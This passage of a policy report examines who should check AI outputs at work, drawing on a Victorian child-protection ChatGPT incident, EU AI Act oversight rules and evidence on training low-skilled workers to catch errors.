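Reviewers also become a bottleneck when output grows. Say the council sends 2,000 letters a week, 2 per cent of which contain a serious error. Five reviewers, each spending six minutes per letter, can just read them all in a 40-hour week, and they catch 32 of the 40 errors. The council then brings in AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and the number of letters triples. Now 120 letters a week contain a serious error, but the reviewers can still read only 2,000 letters, so they catch 32 errors, or 27 per cent. Clerks checking their own letters would catch 48. The reviewers could read every letter if they spent two minutes on each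 instead of six, but they would presumably miss more of the errors in the letters they read.

Central reviewers also know less about each case. A letter can follow the appeal rules and still be wrong because the tenant moved out in March, and the housing officer who visited may be the only person who knows that.

### Four conditions that decide between them

The harm from having few checkers depends on whether someone reviews outputs before they take effect, how much damage a missed error would do, whether non-experts can spot the errors, and whether the person who spots one has the authority to stop the work.

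A review point helps only if the reviewer reads the output properly, and a manager who signs 60 documents in an afternoon does not. Authors may also check their own work less carefully when they know that somebody else will review it, so the review would partly replace their own check.

The harm a missed error could do determines how much review is worth paying for. If a six-minute check costs the council £3, 2 per cent of letters are wrong and reviewers catch 80 per cent of those, the council spends about £190 for each error it stops. That is worth spending to correct a deadline that could lead to a tenant losing their home, but not to fix a clumsy greeting. Where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, the council can send most letters unchecked and have specialists read a sample to find recurring faults.

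The visibility of errors matters because noticing a possible error and verifying it are separate skills. Suppose the council, again handling 2,000 letters a week, asks clerks to send any letter that looks odd to a specialist before it goes out. They hold 16 of the 40 wrong letters and 98 of the 1,960 correct ones. Specialists can check those 114 letters in about 11 hours, compared with 200 hours for all 2,000, but they never see the 24 wrong letters that no clerk questioned. If training helped clerks notice 60 per cent of the errors instead of 40 per cent, specialists would see eight more wrong letters each week.

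An organization can therefore more safely rely on a few people to verify AI outputs than to notice which ones look wrong. But only specialists would notice some errors, such as a plausible but wrong drug dose, so they have to review outputs that might contain such errors even if nobody has questioned them.

Clerks will hold letters only if they are allowed to do so on suspicion alone. At the rates above, about six in seven held letters would be fine, so a manager who judged clerks by their false alarms would soon stop them from holding any.

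### A court report in Victoria

The case mentioned earlier, in which an Australian child protection worker used ChatGPT for a court report, shows how an error can get past review. The fullest account is *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), the state's privacy regulator.

The case concerned a young child whose parents faced charges for sexual offences, though not against the child. The Children's Court had already made interim orders removing the child from their care. The worker wrote a report in about September 2023 to help the court decide on longer-term protection. Such reports assess the risks to the child and the parents' ability to keep the child safe.

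One part of this report recorded that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. A later part listed the same doll as a strength of the household, because the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys". The report also used American spellings, contained sentences that made no sense, and often described the parents too favourably.

The team manager reviewed the report and signed it off, and it went to the court. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, a lawyer for the department read it and was concerned about its odd language and the quality of the risk assessment. The lawyer suspected that ChatGPT had been used and told the local child protection office. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. OVIC found that the errors had not changed any decision about the child.

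The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and make the work look more professional, but claimed to have removed names first and to have checked and edited the results. OVIC concluded that the worker had probably entered names and other personal details. Given what was left in the report, it also doubted that the worker had checked the results carefully.

Colleagues had known about the worker's use of ChatGPT for three or four months, possibly longer, because the worker had shown them how to use it. The department had no specific rules about such tools at the time. It had run three sessions on the risks of generative AI, but only for managers and leaders, who were meant to discuss them with their teams. OVIC judged this an ineffective way to educate the workforce.

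### What a specialist or a trained worker would have caught

Anyone who read the whole report attentively could have found the contradiction about the doll, without any special skill or knowledge of AI. The worker and the manager both missed it, or saw it and let it pass, so inattention may have been a bigger problem than lack of knowledge.

Other errors were harder to spot because a reader would need the case file to see that the report described the parents' actions and the care of the child inaccurately. An AI specialist from another office would probably have recognised the style of a chatbot and asked how the worker had written the report, but without the file they couldn't have said which claims about the family were false. The lawyer was well placed to check the report because they knew what such reports normally sound like and what a risk assessment should contain.

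The department then had senior child protection staff look for other examples in all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled in a year. They found signs of possible ChatGPT use in 100. They often couldn't tell whether poor content came from ChatGPT or from weak practice in the unit, and sometimes reached different conclusions about the same case. Checkers protect a child by noticing that a paragraph is bad, not by working out where it came from. The reviewers thought none of the other cases could have affected the assessment of risk as seriously as the first.

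Training might have prevented the problem altogether by teaching the worker not to enter client information into public AI tools or use them for child protection queries. The department issued guidance with these rules in October 2023, after the worker had written the report. Teaching them would have been easier than training the worker to catch the errors. The worker claimed to have checked already, so a general reminder to check might have changed little. An instruction to compare every statement about risk with the case notes would have been more useful, because it would have sent the worker back to the notes about the doll.

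The department had in effect trained its reviewers but not its authors. OVIC does not record whether this manager had attended a session, so the sign-off doesn't show that the training failed. One failure also doesn't show how often managers' checks work, because a report that a manager corrects before it reaches the court never leads to an investigation.

Staff training after the incident did little to fill the gap. The department had a workforce of about 7,000, and its two "Lunch and Learn" sessions drew 550 and 500 people. Both sessions dealt mostly with external threats such as phishing, and the slides for the first had one bullet point on AI's risks and limitations. Nearly 900 employees had opened the ChatGPT website on work devices in the second half of 2023, but only ten replied when the department asked them for examples of how they used such tools.

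OVIC ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection staff until November 2026, rather than rely on wider training or better reviewers. It decided that the risks in child protection were too great for policy and guidance alone to manage. The department accepted the order but called the incident isolated. When a missed error could leave a child in danger and nobody can reliably see how staff are using a tool, blocking the tool may be safer than arguing over who should check its outputs.

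### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act contains both approaches. Article 4 concerns the AI literacy of staff in general, while Articles 14 and 26 concern the people who oversee "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for certain sensitive purposes, such as ranking job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act applies to organizations in the EU, and to some outside it if people use their AI outputs in the EU.

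| | Article 4 | Article 14 | Article 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Suppliers and users of any AI system | Suppliers of high-risk systems | Organizations using high-risk systems |
| Main duty | Support the AI literacy of staff | Design systems that people can oversee | Assign oversight to capable people with authority |
| In force by December 2026? | Yes | No | No |
| Approach it favours | Broad literacy, at no set level | Named overseers | Named overseers |

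The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened Article 4 in July 2026. Since February 2025, Article 4 had required organizations to take measures to ensure, as best they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. Organizations must now take measures that "support the development" of AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers justified the change by saying that a strict duty didn't suit every organization and burdened smaller firms in particular.

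AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), an article from a German online learning platform, welcomes the change as pragmatic and says it keeps the duty in place. Employers must still consider what their staff already know and how they will use AI, so giving everyone the same short course may not be enough. But an employer could plausibly meet much of the duty with optional courses, even if the people who most needed them didn't take them.

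The Act's definition of AI literacy covers the knowledge and skills to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks, but it doesn't mention catching errors. The definition appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts. Most office use of AI, including drafting letters, probably falls outside the high-risk category, so Article 4 is the main one of the three that applies to it.

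According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand their limits, detect unexpected behaviour, interpret outputs correctly, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. If each person misses 40 per cent of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, only 16 per cent get past both. If they tend to be fooled by the same faces, the second person catches far fewer of the false matches that the first missed.

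Article 26 comes closest to the conditions described above. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organizations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed creates certain risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The article sets no minimum number of overseers or maximum caseload, so an employer might name only one person.

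IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams point to an organizational chart and assume it satisfies this duty. A chart can show who holds the job, but not whether they can recognise a bad output or have time to look for one. Employers also can't avoid the duties by putting a person in the process. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a post on a legal blog, notes that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk.

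The Digital Omnibus postponed these oversight duties without changing their wording. They will apply from December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, and from August 2028 to those in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

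For now, the law encourages broad AI literacy but requires little of it. It will later require named overseers for a limited set of uses. Neither approach fits a case like Victoria's well. An employer can't assign an overseer to a tool it doesn't know its staff are using.

### Do the rules expect too much of people?

Human oversight works only if the overseers can do what the rules assume. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that they often can't. People trust accurate systems more, and the more they trust a system, the less likely they are to detect its failures. By the post's argument, more capable AI systems are therefore harder to supervise. The post criticises the Act's Article 14 for failing to acknowledge these problems.

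The adopted text requires suppliers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. But awareness seems to be a weak remedy, judging by the experiments in which warnings made little difference to whether people accepted bad advice.

A 2025 law article, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, criticizes the Act for giving this job to suppliers, because overreliance also depends on a tool's design and the circumstances of its use. A supplier can put a warning on the screen, but it can't stop a manager from giving each overseer 400 cases a day. The article also questions how anyone could enforce a requirement of awareness. A regulator can confirm that a warning exists, but would struggle to show that an overseer had it in mind at a given time.

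Defenders of the rules can reply that imperfect oversight can still be worthwhile. The stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks, especially those that remain after other safeguards, and an overseer who catches a third of the remaining errors does some good. Overseers can also act without spotting the error themselves, for example by stopping the system after 30 rejected applicants make the same complaint.

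Article 26 makes employers responsible for the overseers' competence, authority and support, which partly answers the objection about suppliers. An employer that took "support" seriously would limit caseloads. It could also plant errors to test whether its overseers have the abilities the law assumes.

A system can also become safer even as it becomes harder to supervise. Suppose a tool gets 10 per cent of 1,000 cases wrong and its overseer catches 60 per cent of the errors, so 40 get through. A better tool gets only 1 per cent wrong, but the overseer, who has grown used to its being right, catches only 20 per cent of the errors, so eight get through. If the better results lead the employer to use the new tool for 5,000 cases, 40 errors will get through again, and more if the overseer's attention slips further.

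The critics are right that appointing someone to oversee an AI system doesn't make that person able to do it. That isn't a reason to drop human oversight from the rules, because the power to override or stop a system is useful whenever somebody finds a fault. Their criticism applies most strongly to an employer that lowers its other safeguards because a person is supposed to be watching.

### Who gains and loses influence at work

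The studies described so far measured accuracy, not influence, so this example is reasoning rather than evidence. Suppose an assistant recommends closing a tenant's complaint about damp. The housing officer who visited the flat thinks this is wrong but can't explain what the assistant missed. The manager has to choose between one person's unease and a recommendation with four tidy reasons, which is easier to defend if someone asks about it later. An officer who could point out that the recommendation didn't account for the second inspection would probably win the argument.

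People who can make such objections gain influence because their colleagues need them. In Huang and colleagues' model, access to AI makes good checkers more valuable to an employer, which should help them negotiate better pay or more say over how the work is done. If the good checkers are already senior, as the most sophisticated AI users at KPMG tended to be, the gap in influence between senior and junior staff widens. Whoever chooses the tool and writes its instructions also gains influence, because fewer people can question the results of those choices.

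Front-line staff lose most when their knowledge is hard to put into words or never enters the system. Members of the public can lose too. A tenant who is given too short a deadline has the strongest reason to check it, but may not know that the rules allow longer.

Specialists in checking AI outputs don't always benefit from the role. An overseer with a title but no time or authority may take the blame for errors that nobody could have caught at the pace required. And a junior clerk can be better off with a specialist to turn to, since handing a doubtful letter to the specialist is easier than telling a supervisor that it's wrong.

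EU law will do a little to help people subject to these systems. Employers will have to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but this doesn't give workers a right to contest its outputs. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems, but a Council of the EU working paper raised it as an example of a rule affected by the postponement of the high-risk rules. Until those rules apply, a worker who wants to challenge an AI output will depend mostly on other laws, a union or a manager willing to listen.

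## Which training designs reach the least prepared workers?

Workers with little schooling or weak digital skills are more likely to get training if their employer gives them a place on a course and paid time to attend than if they have to find a course and ask to take it. No published trial appears to have tested this for AI courses, and trials of other training suggest that raising attendance is much easier than raising skill. Employers can also arrange work so that errors take less skill to catch, which helps people who never take a course.

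### Paid time and automatic places

Free courses still take up working time. If an hour of a council clerk's time costs £30, a free one-hour course for 1,000 clerks costs the employer £30,000. Lack of time was the main obstacle in the international survey of adults described earlier, and an employer can remove it by putting the course on the rota and arranging cover for the people attending. Without cover, a receptionist who gets an hour for training will probably skip the course or click through it between visitors.

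Governments can share the cost of this time. In Germany, the state generally pays all of a small firm's training costs and 75 per cent of wages for the hours staff spend learning, according to the OECD. For low-skilled workers catching up on a vocational qualification, it pays up to 100 per cent of wages at firms of any size. But the general support covers only courses of at least 120 hours, so an afternoon teaching a clerk to check letters wouldn't qualify.

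An employer could also enrol everyone automatically and let people decline. This would include people who see no reason to train, most of whom don't respond to an open invitation. Many places would go unused, judging by IBM, where staff never opened a quarter of the free courses they had signed up for. The completion rate could fall even as more people finished. For example, if 250 of 1,000 employees signed up on their own and 100 finished, the completion rate would be 40 per cent. If the employer enrolled all 1,000 and 200 finished, the rate would be only 20 per cent, even though twice as many people had finished.

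### Vouchers

Vouchers and individual learning accounts let people choose a course and pay for it with public money. In January 2006 the Swiss government posted vouchers worth 200, 750 or 1,500 Swiss francs to 2,437 randomly chosen adults aged 20 to 60, who could spend them on any course that started by July. *Money Matters* (Messer and Wolter, 2009) reports that 18.4 per cent of recipients used them, including 9.5 per cent of those with only compulsory schooling and 26.3 per cent of those with a degree or similar qualification.

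Some of these people would have paid for a course anyway. Messer and Wolter estimated how many by comparing the recipients with about 14,000 people who hadn't received a voucher. The table shows what happened to every 100 vouchers sent to each group.

| Highest education | Paid for training people would have taken anyway | Led to extra training | Share of used vouchers that changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
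| Compulsory schooling | 3.7 | 6.1 | 37.7% |
| Upper secondary | 8.7 | 6.6 | 56.8% |
| Degree or similar | 17.7 | 5.5 | 76.3% |
| University graduates only | 19.6 | 1.8 | 91.4% |

The voucher scheme seems to have drawn about as many extra people into training from the least educated group as from the most educated, and very few university graduates. Counting only used vouchers would make it look as if the scheme mainly helped the well educated.

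The effect across all recipients could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 8 extra people per 100 vouchers, and the estimates for each group are even less certain. Schwerdt, Messer and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of Adult Education Vouchers on the Labor Market*, followed the participants for another year and concluded that better-educated people were more likely to respond to the offer. They found no significant average effect on earnings or employment, though people with less education seemed the most likely to benefit from a course.

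The government spent money on the 200-franc voucher, which 12.6 per cent of recipients used, without significantly increasing the number of people who trained. The larger vouchers did increase it. Based on the published rates, each extra person in training cost up to about 2,500 francs with the 750-franc voucher and 4,300 francs with the 1,500-franc voucher. These costs exceed the value of the vouchers because the government also paid for people who would have trained without one.

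Giving vouchers only to low-skilled workers still subsidises some training that would have happened anyway. *The impact of training vouchers on low-skilled workers* (Hidalgo, Oosterbeek and Webbink, 2014) tested €1,000 vouchers in the Netherlands. Over two years, the share of workers who trained rose by almost 20 percentage points from a base of 45 per cent. But almost 60 per cent of the subsidy went to training that would have happened without it, and wages didn't rise significantly.

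Public money can also replace what employers would have spent on training. Messer and Wolter found no sign of this in the Swiss trial, but the version of the study published in 2012 found that the vouchers appeared to crowd out training that firms paid for, according to *Adult education*, a research page by one of its economists. What Works Growth's *How to evaluate employment training* gives British policymakers the same warning. It adds that incentives may need to be high because many low-skilled people face real barriers to taking part.

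Vouchers are a poor fit for AI training because most introductory courses are free, though they make more sense for longer courses that charge fees. South Korea offers up to 350,000 won a year to about 10,000 adults aged 30 and over for courses in AI and digital skills, and Spain pays 70 per cent of the cost of short accredited courses for adults. A clerk who can't leave the counter would gain more if the same money paid for someone to cover the counter during training.

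### Advice and personal invitations

The OECD argues that governments rely too heavily on financial incentives for AI skills. It says that career guidance, partnerships with companies and schemes that train trainers reach a wider and more diverse audience. Unions can also help, as in Denmark, where they sit with employers and government on councils that plan retraining.

The Swiss trial gives some reason for caution about advice, because a free advice line made no detectable difference to whether people used their vouchers. Half of the recipients got the line's number, and 17.1 per cent of them used their voucher, compared with 19.8 per cent of the others. But people had to ring the line themselves, which those who saw no point in training were unlikely to do. A supervisor or union representative might have more success by approaching a kitchen assistant and explaining what the course is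 for. This takes a few minutes per person, but it fails when the supervisor invites only the staff who seem promising.

### Does compulsory training teach people anything?

Making training compulsory gets people to complete it. UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare provider, requires all its employees to take cybersecurity training every year, and on average 83.7 per cent were up to date during a study in 2023. By comparison, 39 per cent of eligible British civil servants completed the one-hour course on innovation in 2024. According to Witts's *Phishing Training Falls Short*, the American course takes 35 to 40 minutes, which adds up to about 12,000 working hours a year for some 19,500 employees.

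There was little sign that the annual phishing course did any good. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tracked who clicked on links in ten fake emails that the organization sent over eight months. People who had taken the course in the past month were about as likely to click as people who hadn't taken it for more than a year.

This is evidence against compulsory training, but it isn't conclusive. New employees have to take the course within weeks of joining, so hardly anyone in the comparison can have been completely untrained. Comparing recent with less recent training would miss any benefit that people gained from the first course and retained.

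People can also receive training without paying attention to it. Most employees who clicked on a fake email landed on a page that taught them how to spot such emails. More than half of these visits ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed the material in only 24 per cent of visits. Employees didn't leave sooner on later visits, so repetition doesn't seem to have been the problem. Ho and colleagues think staff probably saw security as secondary to their work.

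An employer could require staff to pass a test instead of attending a course. Clerks who can already find the errors in a set of sample letters would skip the lesson, so the teaching would go to those who need it. But a single mistake is a poor basis for choosing whom to teach. In a typical simulated phishing exercise at UC San Diego Health, about 10 per cent of staff clicked the link, but over eight months more than 56 per cent did so at least once.

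Compulsory courses for the weakest performers may not bring them up to the level of their colleagues either. Ho and colleagues describe a study by Gordon and colleagues in which employees who had failed at least five fake-email tests had to take an intensive course. Afterwards, they still failed more often than other staff. The study apparently had no similar untrained group for comparison, so they might have done worse without the course.

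### Helping people finish

The cheapest way to help people finish a course is a short prompt at the start that asks them to plan when they will study or to think about why the course matters to them. In earlier trials on a few courses, planning prompts raised completion by as much as 29 per cent (Young, 2020, *Massive Study of Online Teaching Ends With Surprising — and ‘Deflating’ — Result*).

Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues then tried prompts of both kinds on about 250,000 students in 247 online courses from Harvard, MIT and Stanford. They report in *Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education* (2020) that planning prompts made students more active for the first few weeks but did not raise completion. Prompts about the value of the course raised completion in developing countries, but only in courses that students there had been less likely to finish than students elsewhere.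 Machine learning did little to help predict which courses would have such a gap or choose the right prompt for each person. The researchers conclude that average effects can shrink to about a tenth of their original size when a method spreads from a few courses to many.

An employer loses little by adding a prompt, but a prompt doesn't give a clerk with a full shift time to train. Asanov, Asanov and colleagues (2023) point out in *System-, teacher-, and student-level interventions for improving participation in online learning* that school pupils' engagement depends on their teachers and schools as well as on the pupils. Staff engagement with training depends on managers in much the same way.

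Extra help within a course can improve results if people use it. Per Scholas, an American organization that trains people for technology jobs, added an automated tutor to its IT support course to set practice problems and give hints and feedback. In a randomised trial with 134 classes and 2,543 learners, those with access to the tutor were 25 per cent more likely to earn an industry certificate within a month of the course ending. The tutor had no effect on how many people completed the course (American Institutes for Research, *Intelligent Tutoring Increases Workforce Certification Rates by 25%*, 2026).

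Nearly half of the learners with access never opened the tutor. Workshift's *What we got wrong and right about bringing AI into workforce training*, written by managers at the two organizations that ran the project, says that learners preferred tools they already knew but weren't hostile to the tutor. Those who tried it used it about six times, for a little over two hours in total. If only users benefited, their average gain must have been about twice the average for all learners with access. For example, if 40 per cent of learners would have earned the certificate without the tutor and 50 per cent did with access to it, the rate among users would have risen by about 20 percentage points.

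The published summaries don't break down usage by schooling or computer skill, so the tutor may have helped mainly people who were already comfortable with new software. Per Scholas and its partner now test different ways of introducing a tool instead of assuming people will use it. An employer could likewise have everyone open the tool and solve one problem during the first session.

Fixed classes with a teacher tend to have much higher completion rates than self-paced courses, but they cost more and exclude people whose shifts clash with the timetable. Coaching only the people who are falling behind is cheaper. In the Indian internship described earlier, people who were inactive in the first week rarely finished any self-paced course, so a coach would need to call early. At the council's rate of £30 an hour, half-hour calls to 100 inactive employees would cost £1,500. The calls would achieve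 little if the coach could offer only encouragement and not practical help, such as a different shift.

Some workers need other skills before an AI course can help them. According to the OECD, Italy's provincial adult education centres teach literacy and Italian to low-skilled adults and migrants, and require fewer hours from people who can show what they already know. A separate preparatory course also gives people another chance to drop out. Teaching people to search the council's policies as part of the AI course would avoid the need for an extra course.

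People also need equipment and an internet connection. *Establishing the Colorado Applied AI Workforce Initiative* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that 15.5 per cent of households in Colorado's rural San Luis Valley have no home broadband, and therefore recommends in-person teaching and courses that use little data. Shorter courses help more people finish, but if an employer cuts an hour-long course to 20 minutes by dropping practice, people will learn less about checking AI outputs.

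### Practice on errors from the job

The American phishing trial gives only weak support to the idea that people learn most from their own mistakes. Ho and colleagues compared four kinds of training page with no training. Two gave general advice and two explained the fake email the person had just fallen for. Within each pair, one page was plain text and the other asked questions. Averaged over the ten emails, people in each of the four trained groups clicked about 12 per cent of the time, compared with nearly 14 per cent in the untrained group. Tailoring the lesson to the mistake made no visible difference, perhaps because so few people read it.

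The format seemed to matter more among people who finished the training. Those who completed a page with questions were 19 per cent less likely to click on a later fake email, while those who completed several plain pages were more likely to click. But Ho and colleagues acknowledge that people who answer every question may simply be more careful than those who close the page.

A council could hold a practice session on spotting AI errors during paid time. Housing clerks would read 20 old drafts, six of them with known errors, and use the policy database as they would at their desks. After each draft, they would see the right answer and the rule behind it. The session would include correct drafts because clerks who see only errors may learn to reject everything. Aspen Institute's *The AI Upskilling Conundrum* also recommends realistic scenarios over passive videos, and warns that completing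 an online course doesn't show that someone can use AI well in their own industry.

If a specialist spent 15 hours preparing the drafts and 60 clerks attended for two hours each, the session would take 135 hours of staff time, worth about £4,000. It might still not improve checking in ordinary work, because clerks who know that a test contains errors will look harder than they do during routine tasks. The drafts will also go out of date when the council changes its assistant.

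The council would also have to repeat the practice. In earlier studies that Ho and colleagues review, people's scores on security quizzes fell back to their starting level four or five months after training, and in one case after a month. In another study, people who received phishing training did no better than people who only received an email warning them about the consequences of failing again. Some of the benefit of training may therefore come from the reminder, which costs far less than a course.

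### Making errors easier to catch

*New study reveals gaps in common types of cybersecurity training*, a University of Chicago article about the phishing trial, recommends that organizations look beyond training to technical defences. Its example is multi-factor authentication, with which a thief who gets an employee's password still needs a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone.

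The council could treat its appeal deadlines the same way. If the letter template inserted "21 days" from the official rules and the assistant wrote only the explanation, a clerk who didn't know the rules could no longer send out the wrong deadline. Other measures leave the assistant's draft unchanged but make it easier to check.

| Measure | How it helps someone with little training | Main cost | How it fails |
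|---|---|---|---|
| Clear rules on permitted use | They don't have to judge which tasks are safe | Keeping the rules current | Staff turn to a private chatbot |
| Checklist | They know which details to compare with the file | A minute or two per output | Staff tick the boxes without looking |
| Required sources | They know where to verify a claim | Time to open and read the source | The source doesn't support the claim and they can't tell |
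| Review point | A second person reads the output before it takes effect | Reviewers' time | Reviewers get more than they can read |
| Named person to ask | They only have to notice that something may be wrong | That person's time | The person is away, or staff fear looking foolish |

Setting rules and naming a person to answer questions would probably take the least staff time to start with. If 300 clerks each asked one question a week and each answer took five minutes, a specialist would spend 25 hours a week answering them. A two-minute checklist for 2,000 letters a week would take about 67 hours, a third of the time needed for a full review. The council might therefore use the checklist only for letters that affect someone's home or income.

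There is some evidence that help at the moment of decision works better than a lesson beforehand. In the experiments described earlier, warnings on suspicious emails helped more than the voluntary training page, and reliability scores helped physicians who had already taken an AI course.

These measures reach everyone who uses the approved tool, including people who would never enrol on a course. They do little for a worker who turns to a private chatbot, as in the Victorian case. They can also leave workers with less practice. Clerks who rely on the template for every deadline may not notice an incorrect update, so a few people still have to know the rules.

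### Three proposals

*Building an AI-ready workforce* (Grant, 2026), from the Learning and Work Institute, a British research organization, reports that 25 per cent of large firms use AI extensively, compared with 11 per cent of small businesses, and that 26 per cent of small organizations don't use it at all. The institute wants the government to give employers better information and stronger incentives to invest in skills. It also calls for better leadership and more flexible technical courses.

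This could lead more small firms to offer training. But the institute proposes a skills system for "knowledge workers", which is less likely to help cleaners or shop staff. Employers may also spend the incentive on their best-qualified people, as they tend to do with training generally, unless the government attaches conditions.

The OECD pays more attention than the institute to who gets left out. It wants governments to tie subsidies more closely to AI literacy, especially for the people most at risk from the transition, and to expand guidance and flexible courses. It also warns that outreach and targeted money will have limited impact if the training system remains complex, inflexible or dependent on employers. Dependence on employers is a problem for the institute's approach, because a temporary worker gains little from an incentive paid to a firm that may not keep them.

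The Federation of American Scientists proposes a much smaller programme that directly teaches people to check AI outputs. It would train 1,000 people in one urban and one rural region of Colorado, where only about 15 per cent of employers using AI had trained their current staff in the previous six months. Participants would be jobseekers, employees of smaller organizations and local public workers. They would practise on real or realistic tasks, including testing outputs and protecting data, and independent assessors would record their skills.

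Each participant would also build a simple AI agent. In the federation's example, a county employee's agent finds the relevant policy, drafts a notice to a resident, cites its sources, flags missing facts and stops for approval. This comes close to what the council's clerks need, and participants would learn a safer way of working as they train. But building an agent could put off someone who struggles with a spreadsheet. If places go to whoever applies first, they may also go to the keenest workers. Reserving places for people with little schooling or weak digital skills would reduce that risk.

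Of the three, the Colorado plan seems most likely to show whether people learned to check AI outputs, because it assesses what they can do. It has no results yet, and 1,000 people is a tiny share of the state's workforce. The OECD's and the institute's proposals could reach far more workers, but subsidies and incentives mainly affect who gets a place on a course.

### What an employer should record

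European employers already have a reason to keep training records. In *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*, the law firm CMS recommends that organizations record the training sessions and workshops they run. CMS wrote this before the EU weakened its AI literacy rule in July 2026. A list of sessions could satisfy that advice without showing who attended. The European Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Those examples could include records broken down by group.

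To find out whether a programme reached the least prepared workers, an employer needs to record offers, enrolments, completions and errors caught separately for each group. The table gives invented figures for a council that compares staff by schooling. The test results come from a random sample of each group, including people who never took the course.

| | Staff with a degree | Staff who left school at 16 |
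|---|---|---|
| Number of staff | 400 | 200 |
| Offered a place in paid time | 400 | 80 |
| Enrolled | 160 | 32 |
| Finished | 80 | 16 |
| Errors caught, before and after | 50%, then 52% | 35%, then 36% |
| Correct drafts wrongly held, before and after | 10%, then 10% | 10%, then 11% |

Graduates account for 80 of the 96 people who finished, but staff who had left school at 16 were just as interested when offered a place. In both groups, 40 per cent of those offered a place enrolled, and half of those who enrolled finished. The gap arose because the council offered places to only 80 of the 200 staff who had left school at 16, so it should extend the offer to the rest before it spends money on coaches or prompts.

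The last two rows suggest that the less educated staff became slightly more suspicious of all drafts and no better at telling good ones from bad. But changes of one or two points could easily be due to chance or to a difference in difficulty between the two sets of drafts. Difficulty varied widely in the American phishing trial, where under 2 per cent of untrained staff clicked on one fake email about a password and 31 per cent clicked on another about holiday policy. The council should therefore give half the sample one set of drafts before the course and the other set afterwards, and reverse the order for the rest.

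To identify the least prepared, the council could compare staff by digital skill, first language, experience of AI and job grade, as well as by schooling. Some people won't want to tell their employer when they left school, but job grade is already on file and is a reasonable substitute. Publishing results only for large enough groups would keep individuals from being identified.

To measure the course's effect, the council could offer it to a randomly chosen half of its staff and test both halves before offering it to the rest. Low completion makes this difficult. If 20 per cent of those offered the course finish it, and each then catches 10 percentage points more errors, the first half will catch only 2 percentage points more than the second on average. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, the council would need about 1,900 people in each half, each reading five drafts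 with errors in them. If paid time and a booked place raised completion to 80 per cent, about 120 people in each half would be enough. Both numbers are minimums, because some people are consistently better readers than others. A council with a poorly attended course would have to pool its results with other councils or hold a lottery among applicants, in which case the result would apply only to people who apply.
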